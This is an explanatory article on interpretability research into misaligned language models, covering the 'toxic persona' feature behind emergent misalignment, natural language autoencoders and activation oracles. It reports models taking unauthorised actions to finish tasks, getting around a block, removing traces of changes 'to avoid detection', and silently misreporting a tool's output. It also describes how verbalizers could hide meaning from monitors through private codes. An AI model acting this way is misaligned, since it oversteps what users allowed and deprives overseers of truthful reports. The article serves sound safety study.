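Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with wrong advice on eight subjects, training on 6,000 examples from one subject at a time. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

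To measure the effect, they asked each model 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

Nothing in a dataset about cars mentions robbing banks, so the researchers looked for what had changed inside the model. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before its chat training. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature,

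$$\Delta_i = \overline{z_i}^{\,\text{after}} - \overline{z_i}^{\,\text{before}}$$

where the bar means an average over all the tokens. Comparing a model's internals before and after training in this way is known as model diffing. Keeping the SAE fixed makes the two averages comparable, as long as its dictionary still suits the fine-tuned model.

The researchers averaged this increase over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by it and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature at the same strength and picked the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they looked for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and they kept the ten features that most strongly control misalignment.

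The steering step mattered a great deal, because someone who only read the labels of the features that changed most would have started with the wrong ones. The feature with the strongest effect when steered had only the tenth-largest increase in activity, and none of the nine features above it made the final list. Another of the final ten had ranked 573rd.

### Evidence for the name "toxic persona"

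Wang and colleagues call the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. They use "persona feature" to mean one that represents a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than a single trait. They base the name on what activates the feature and how it affects the model's output. On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as Second World War airmen joking about shooting at mansions. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The tokens it promotes most directly include "killing" and "executions". When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature, the answers sounded like those of a comically evil character.

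They also tested the label on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without limits, while others use a different trick, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. The feature reaches a higher peak on a random character jailbreak than on a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and a higher peak than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

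That is good evidence for "toxic" and weaker evidence for "persona". The model that sorted the prompts counted one as a character jailbreak only if the character was transgressive, so the test can't separate having a character from being transgressive. Polite characters and toxic text without a character would have made better close negatives. The feature also tends to stay active over long passages, often peaking on tokens with no obvious connection to the label. Its fuzzing score depends on the exact tokens, so it would probably be low even if the label were right.

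Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. One is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. This suggests an explanation for the bank robbery. GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including some who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on bad car advice would strengthen its tendency to imitate those characters, because imitating them makes the bad advice more likely, and the model would then show their other habits too.

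### Steering misalignment up and down

Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The other candidate features serve as a rough control, since the researchers steered with all 1,000 at the same strength and most had a smaller effect. The increase in the original model's misalignment is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected features using the same 44 questions on which they reported the effect. The suppression is more convincing, since they did most of the selection on the original model.

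The push was large enough to leave some doubt about what the feature does without steering. The standard push was 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. The SAE uses 64 features per token. If those were equally strong and at right angles to one another, each would have a length of $1/\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.13, on the same scale. Real features vary a lot in strength, so this is only a rough guide, but a push of 0.4 is probably larger than the feature's normal contribution ever is. Steering downwards has a similar problem, because it subtracts the same amount at every token, however active the feature is there, and so can remove more than fine-tuning added.

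A separate experiment gives better evidence that fine-tuning works through this feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it then predicted each fine-tuning dataset. This improved its predictions on every dataset of wrong advice and worsened them on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training strengthens whatever improves predictions, so training on wrong advice would tend to strengthen this feature. The experiment doesn't show how much of the final misbehaviour is due to the feature, since training may also change many other things.

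The toxic persona feature doesn't account for every kind of misbehaviour either, and "bad behaviour" would have been too broad a label for any of the ten features. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in the same mix of ways as a model steered with any single feature.

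A group at the University of Bonn has since found much the same pattern in four open-weight models. In Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and returned misaligned models to nearly their normal rates of misaligned answers. The group also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's account of where the personas come from.

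Researchers can also find such a direction without an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe parallel work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the average difference between activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Adding that difference made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models better aligned. The SAE added a set of separate, readable candidates, which led to the idea of a persona. Wang and colleagues say it also led them to that idea faster than simpler methods did.

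### Detecting misalignment in other models

Among the models that OpenAI fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the feature for its increase in nine of the misaligned models. Mixing good and bad training data provided a fairer test. With subtly wrong health advice, which the researchers had not used to choose the feature, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad. The feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. With insecure code, the feature also became more active at 5%, and mild misalignment appeared at 75%.

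OpenAI interprets this as an early warning, and a second result supports that interpretation. GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but they were more deceptive on other evaluations, and the toxic persona feature was more active in them than in models trained not to cheat.

Low activity in the toxic persona feature does not rule out misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some models became both incoherent and misaligned, yet the feature was not very active. The researchers think this is a separate effect with a different cause, which is plausible because misalignment and incoherence rose together. Even so, the feature detects only one route to misalignment. The feature can also stay active after the misaligned behaviour has largely stopped. Training a misaligned model on a small amount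 of correct health advice cut its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level. That might reflect a remaining tendency to misbehave or a harmless trace, and the activity alone isn't enough to tell which.

The researchers knew what behaviour to look for. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature came 58th and three sarcasm features came between 45th and 73rd, so someone patient enough to read through the labels could still have found them. Two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000.

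### What features and verbalizations showed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes rare sessions in which early versions of the model took steps that users had not authorised in order to finish a task, and in a few cases concealed them. Nobody had trained this behaviour on purpose. The investigators examined these sessions with an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They also used a verbalizer, which learns to write text from which a second model can rebuild the activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

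The table compares the two readings at or near the same points in four sessions.

| What the model was doing | Some of the active features | Some of the verbalizer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for credentials | security risks and data leaks; unsafe or risky code; persisting after failure | "longshot", "risky" |
| Planning a way around a block | evasion; secrecy; policy violation | "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern" |
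| Removing traces of an unauthorised change | strategic manipulation | "cleanup to avoid detection" |
| Using an answer it was told not to look at | cheating; avoiding suspicion | "maintaining plausible deniability" |

Agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, because both readings come from the model's activations, which also hold whatever the model has just read and written. For example, in the session with the forbidden answer, the model's visible reasoning already discussed how to avoid looking suspicious, so neither reading added much. The readings were more useful for judging how the session began. The model had found the answer through an overly broad search, and no worrying feature was active when it wrote that search. This is consistent with an accident, although an SAE can miss things.

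The block is the most instructive case because the readings differ. The features suggest that the model was being sneaky, although the model's own text did not mention evasion or concealment. The verbalizer's text from the moment of the block presents the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic proposes that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who had looked only at the feature labels could easily have concluded that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

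Anthropic's summary, quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online copy of part of the report, covers several of these episodes, including one where the model tried to get around a block. It concludes from the active features that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The report's detailed analysis is more careful, and the evidence supports that version instead. On the search for credentials, it finds that the model was aware its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but it finds no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

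Anthropic also used features to search for problems in bulk during training. It flagged any transcript in which a chosen feature, such as one for deception, reached the top 1% of its usual range. A deception feature can also be active when the model is only reading about deception or writing a deceptive character, so a second system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those cases. In one flagged transcript, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt and shame was active.

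### What raised and lowered the rate of destructive actions

To test for causal effects, Anthropic collected real sessions in which the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It cut each transcript off just before that action and let the model continue many times, with and without steering. It steered with SAE features and two other kinds of direction, emotion vectors and persona vectors. Emotion vectors come from comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Persona vectors come from comparing activations when the model has been told to act with different personalities. Unlike OpenAI's toxic persona feature, they don't come from an SAE.

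Three groups of directions had reliable effects, and all of them were emotion or persona vectors:

- Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common.
- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made them less common.
- Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", also made them less common.

The effects were modest. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the report, uses Anthropic's chart to estimate an increase of about 4% for positive emotions and a decrease of about 5–6% for the other two groups.

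Making the model more "peaceful" unexpectedly increased its destructive actions, seemingly because it deliberated less. The vectors that increased destructive actions also made the model less likely to stop and reason before acting, and the vectors that reduced them had the opposite effect. Anthropic compares this to the way people ruminate when they feel bad. That comparison is speculative, but the investigators did measure the link with deliberation.

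In sessions without any steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model paused to think, while vectors for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active. This makes the result stronger than steering alone would, because the vectors also vary in ordinary runs in the way the explanation requires. Something else in those sessions could still have caused both the vector activity and the action.

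### A feature that can suppress the act it is named after

The SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for credentials. When Anthropic steered the feature on that transcript, turning it up and turning it down both made the search less likely. With the feature turned down, the model carried on with its task by ordinary means and didn't consider the search. With it turned up, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue, even at steering strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

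On some other transcripts, moderately strengthening a feature made the misconduct more common, but strengthening it further made it rarer. Anthropic proposes that such features represent both the risky act and the judgment that it is bad. On this account, a small increase makes the idea of the act more prominent, while a large one triggers the model's tendency to refuse.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let $c$ be the chance that the model considers the act and $r$ the chance that it refuses after considering it. The rate of misconduct is then

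$$c\,(1 - r)$$

| Steering | $c$ | $r$ | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Moderately up | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Strongly up | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The rate is lowest at both ends, for opposite reasons. If a transcript already leads the model towards the act, $c$ starts near 1 and can hardly rise, so turning the feature up only adds refusals. That may be why the credentials transcript showed no increase.

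Anthropic supports the idea that the feature has a negative connotation by comparing its direction with emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions are all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The cosine similarity for those three is a weak 0.13, though unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically be nearer to 0.01. The ten vectors probably also resemble one another, so they shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

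The dual role is therefore a reasonable explanation, but it needs more testing because the detailed curve comes from repeated runs of a single transcript and Anthropic gives no comparison with random pushes of the same size. The experiment does establish that this feature's name does not determine the direction of its effect. "Unsafe and risky code" describes the text on which the feature is active. Whether strengthening the feature leads to more unsafe code depends on what later layers do with it, and that can vary with the situation and the strength of the push.

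Someone monitoring a model can't assume that a strong activation of this feature means misconduct is coming, because the model may be about to refuse instead. Removing a model's "unsafe" features to make it safer might remove part of what makes it refuse. A steering experiment that tried only one strength, or that counted misconduct but not refusals, could have given misleading results about what the feature does.

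### Why comparing before and after was harder for Mythos Preview

Anthropic also tried an approach close to OpenAI's, testing whether training had caused the misconduct by changing how active certain features were. It found no clear relation between how much a feature's activity had changed over training and the effect of steering with it. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a feature that increases or reduces misconduct in one version of the model may not do so in a later one.

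Differences in training make the contrast with GPT-4o less surprising. OpenAI's fine-tuning was short and pushed the model in one direction, whereas Mythos Preview was fully trained on many tasks. Wang and colleagues warned that their method might need different tools for that kind of training. They also kept only the features that passed the steering test, so even in GPT-4o a large shift in a feature's activity did not guarantee a large effect.

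For Mythos Preview, simply searching the training data worked better in some cases. The investigators looked for key phrases and commands from the misconduct and found examples where training had directly rewarded something very similar, which explained those cases without a general "reckless" feature.

### The same combination in later Claude reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goal. It concludes from interpretability analyses that the model is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them. The Mythos Preview results are a reason to read that conclusion narrowly. Internal signs of transgression can show that the model represents an action as crossing a line, but not whether that representation makes it more or less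 likely to take the action. The steering experiments that the report lists instead concern whether the model thinks it is being graded or tested.

By September, white-box analysis (the study of a model's internals) had a smaller place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers it in about four pages, within a discussion of how far to trust the alignment assessment. The company is still interested in this work. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, the team says it now puts more effort into explaining specific incidents and catching misconduct that a model doesn't mention in its output.

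The November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 converts readings of internal states into scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10 for a given internal state. A rating of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. The scores can be compared across many transcripts and several models. But the connection is the judge's interpretation of what was active when the model chose, and the dual-role feature shows that such an interpretation can get the direction wrong. Steering the state both up and down in the same transcripts would test the interpretation.

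## Claude Opus 4.6 replies in Russian: reading activations as text

The verbalizer that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. The other half, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's text, and the text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Anthropic had already used the method in its audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find out why its early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian.

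### From an activation to text and back

An NLA uses three copies of one language model, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy, the target model, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector and a special token where the vector belongs. The researchers replace that token's embedding (its starting vector) with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates a reply of four or five snippets, sampling one token at a time as usual.

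The constant matters because an activation from two-thirds of the way through a model is very different from an embedding. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest scaling the inserted vector to about the 75th-percentile activation length at that layer, which is much longer than a typical embedding. They guess that a vector this long passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the later layers that can interpret it.

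The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It reads the text inside another fixed prompt. The researchers take its activation at the last token of that prompt and apply an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is needed because a model that has just read a description of a state is not in that state itself, and the vectors for the two states lie in different regions of the same space.

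With $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $t$ for the text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2\big]$$

and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\big]}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gets this down to 0.15. The FVE is then $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so the score depends only on direction.

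### Training the two halves

Plain copies of the target model make poor starting points. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed a layer-$\ell$ activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text before each cut. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that they used about 500,000 snippets. They trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation at the last token before the cut, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. This alone brought FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

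For these summaries, Claude was prompted to work out what a language model reading the snippet must be "thinking about", and to list the four or five features that mattered most for predicting the next token. One snippet about Korean court politics broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude noted in its summary that the name "Joseon" needed completing and that the story was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting. The verbalizer therefore learned from the start to write as if it were reporting a model's thoughts, based on guesses by another model that had seen only the text.

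After the warm start, both halves train together on new activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of randomly sampled tokens, and no gradient passes back through the sampling. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

$$r(h, t) = -\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2$$

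For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several texts for the same activation and compares their rewards. If four texts lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2, so training makes the first text more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged.

A further term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, holds the verbalizer back. It measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those of $V_0$, the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. Training then maximises

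$$r(h,t) - \beta\,\text{KL}(V \,\|\, V_0)$$

on average, where the constant $\beta$ sets how much closeness to the original writing style is worth. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### Why the text can be false or unreadable

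The text affects the reward only through $R(t)$. If the reconstructor produces the same activation from two texts, they get the same reward, even if one is true and the other is false or gibberish. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Copying out the input would also score well. Verbalizations do sometimes quote the input, but a complete copy wouldn't fit because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations came from longer contexts. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the text in readable English, but they don't ensure that it is true.

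Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can make up for this. For example, a verbalizer could always write "Korean" where it should write "Russian" and the reverse, while its reconstructor swaps the words back. The rebuilt activations and the FVE would be unchanged, but the text would mislead a human reader. In small experiments in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which used a synthetic setting where the truth was known exactly, verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together consistently developed similar private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, because paraphrasing a verbalization or translating it into French barely lowered FVE. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact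 wording, though a consistent swap of two words could survive translation.

Even without a code, part of a verbalization can go untested. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those example words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state. In that case the claim about softening bad news, which is the part an investigator would care about, would not affect the accuracy of the reconstruction, whether it was true or false.

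An explanation's plausible tone doesn't show that it is accurate either, since much of that tone seems to come from the warm start. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers warm-started an NLA with implausible claims. It ended up reconstructing activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in the Claude NLAs, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the rate rose in three open models as reconstruction improved. The verbalizations did become more informative on the whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could recover known facts from them, such as a user's occupation, and scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test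 for Opus 4.6).

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reran the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found more mixed results. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the verbalizations became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that a language model judged to be true. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made claims about the input text substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the writing vague and hedged. The judge could check claims only against the text, so these results don't directly show that claims about the model's own reasoning are accurate.

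### English prompts, Russian replies

Early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian, so the obvious guess was that the word "vodka" had caused the switch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the prompt's tokens. Its text referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and it described the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. In a model of this kind, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "vodka" could not have caused those early references. The researchers then ran a check that doesn't rely on the verbalizer. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

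To test whether the verbalizer simply mentions foreign languages a lot, the researchers counted the languages named in verbalizations from five transcripts, in each of which the model had switched to a different language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish). The language of the eventual reply appeared in the verbalizations well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. But because the model switched language in all five transcripts, the counts don't show how often foreign languages appear in verbalizations when the model goes on to answer in English.

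The early and persistent references suggested that the fine-tuning data might include foreign prompts that someone had translated into English while mistakenly leaving the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English messages in Russian, and it would have to predict which ones from slight traces in the wording. The researchers looked for such data and found it.

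That discovery is the best evidence in the case, because people can inspect the data without trusting the verbalizer. It doesn't show how much of the behaviour the bad data caused; measuring that would require retraining the model without the data. It is also unclear whether "Russian" in the verbalizations meant that the activations represented the user as a Russian speaker or were part of preparing a Russian reply, though the difference hardly mattered for finding the faulty data. Either may be true, and both would fit the early references and the champagne result.

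Activations can hold clues about a writer's first language. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine different languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language, phrasing the request in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read verbalizations of a few of its own activations on the essay than when it read the essay itself.

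### A tool that returned 492

Automated testing also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output if the output was wrong or surprising. In the case Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the mismatch. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also included an instruction to report results accurately.

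The model might have repeated an answer it had worked out itself, or it might have knowingly concealed what the tool returned. Its reply would look the same either way. The verbalizations suggested that it had computed 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not been planning to deceive.

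They checked this with an attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features, rather than with a transcoder as in the Dallas graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool call. The model's answer drew on both this precomputed result and the tool's output, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, but the precomputed result had more influence.

This is better support than a matching feature label would have been, because the graph estimates what influenced the answer as well as what was present. An intervention like the Dallas swap would test that estimate more directly by suppressing the "ends with 91" features and checking whether the model then reports 492. The graph covers only the arithmetic. The case against planned deception depends on when the word appeared in the verbalizations, and a verbalizer that reads one layer can easily leave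 something out. The researchers' general rule is to look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, which is sensible but can't rule out a plan that the text never mentions.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle reads activations too, but it answers a question that the researcher asks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, its own residual stream $r_i$ at each placeholder changes to

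$$r_i' = r_i + \lVert r_i \rVert \frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation from the target model. The activation contributes only its direction, rescaled to the length of $r_i$. The NLA's verbalizer has the activation in place of an embedding, whereas here it is added to what the oracle has already computed. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that inserting activations the NLA way made their oracles for Qwen3-8B significantly worse in every run, though they didn't test this formally.

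An oracle has no reconstructor. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after those the activations came from. They then tested the oracles on unfamiliar problems, such as naming a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracles matched or beat other methods that use the model's internals on all four main tasks.

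A question to an oracle can suggest its own answer. If a researcher had asked whether Opus 4.6 took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have given a plausible yes without using any information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted text. They also doubt that anyone would have thought to ask that question. Unprompted text is also influenced by suggestion, since the warm start taught the verbalizer to write about what a model is thinking. But that influence is the same for every transcript, so it can't explain why "Russian" came up in one and "Korean" in another.

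Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that an oracle reads the activation and answers the question in a single step, so when it is wrong, nobody can tell whether the reading or the answering failed. Their system first turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers from the text alone. It recovered the gist of passages up to 17 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9 points more often.

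### How reliable the answers are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. For example, they asked whether the assistant had answered "out of ethical concern" instead of asking why it had answered as it did. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, produced a false story about choosing a memorable brand name. The minimal training recipe, which used one narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

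Yes-or-no answers need particular care because, as Bauer and colleagues found, oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the gap between its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83, meaning that a random positive case had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a random negative one. The logits therefore contained information about sycophancy that was missing from the oracle's answers.

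Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will "frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell an oracle's correct answers from its wrong ones. They used the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In the table, AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

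| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, scoring the 20 words | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement of 20 samples | AUC, scoring the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 is useless, because the Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Sampling several answers to the same question and checking how often they agree works much better, and scoring each of the 20 words directly works best. Nearly all the wrong free-form answers named none of the 20 words. They were often generic words like "secret", which the oracle could have taken from the question. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for has no list of words to score, so agreement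 between samples can be used in more cases. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94% were right, but only 19% of the cases met that threshold.

The secret word never appears in the text that the target model reads or writes, so these oracles must have read something from the activations. Many other successes are harder to interpret. Much of an oracle's training is predicting nearby words, so it can often recover the surrounding text and answer from that, as any language model could. To separate these explanations, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, collected 54 short neutral phrases that a model had written both when its problem was complete and when a key fact was missing. The tokens were identical in both situations, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle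 gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

Vague answers were another obstacle. A judge rated 49% of 77 answers about a model's reasoning vague or generic. Some of the specific ones were wrong, as when the oracle mentioned the letters of "BANANA" in a problem about arranging plates. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the work, adds that the oracles confidently make up details when pressed for specifics. In one encouraging result, the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the change while the output still looked normal to another language model.

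Some of these faults come from how the oracles were trained. Bauer and colleagues wrote better training questions, supplied activations from several layers, and trained on the target model's own reasoning. These changes raised the oracles' overall score from 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale where guessing gets zero. The new oracles were less vague and did significantly better on a test that, like the one with the neutral phrases, uses identical tokens from different contexts. They still often make things up, though less when they receive activations from more tokens.

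## Testing the text: edited explanations and altered claims

NLAs have an advantage over activation oracles for catching made-up claims, because their reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, including an altered verbalization. Researchers can edit a verbalization, steer the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, and check whether the model's behavior changes to match the edit. They can also alter a single claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

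### Steering with edited text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a verbalization $t$ of an activation $h$ and rewrite part of it to get $t'$. They pass both versions through the reconstructor $R$ and steer with the difference:

$$\Delta = R(t') - R(t), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the added vector is half as long as the activation $h$. Replacing $h$ with $R(t')$ would delete whatever the reconstruction missed, as would replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other also cancels any error they share.

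However, dividing by the length of $\Delta$ removes information about how far the edit moved the reconstruction. An edit that moves it by 0.3 and one that moves it by 0.003 produce pushes of the same size. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the edited words mattered much to the reconstruction. To judge that, a reader also needs the length of $\Delta$ before rescaling.

### A rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse"

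The first test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same line in Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the preceding line break, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentions a rabbit and includes lines of verse that are not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote everything connected with the rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

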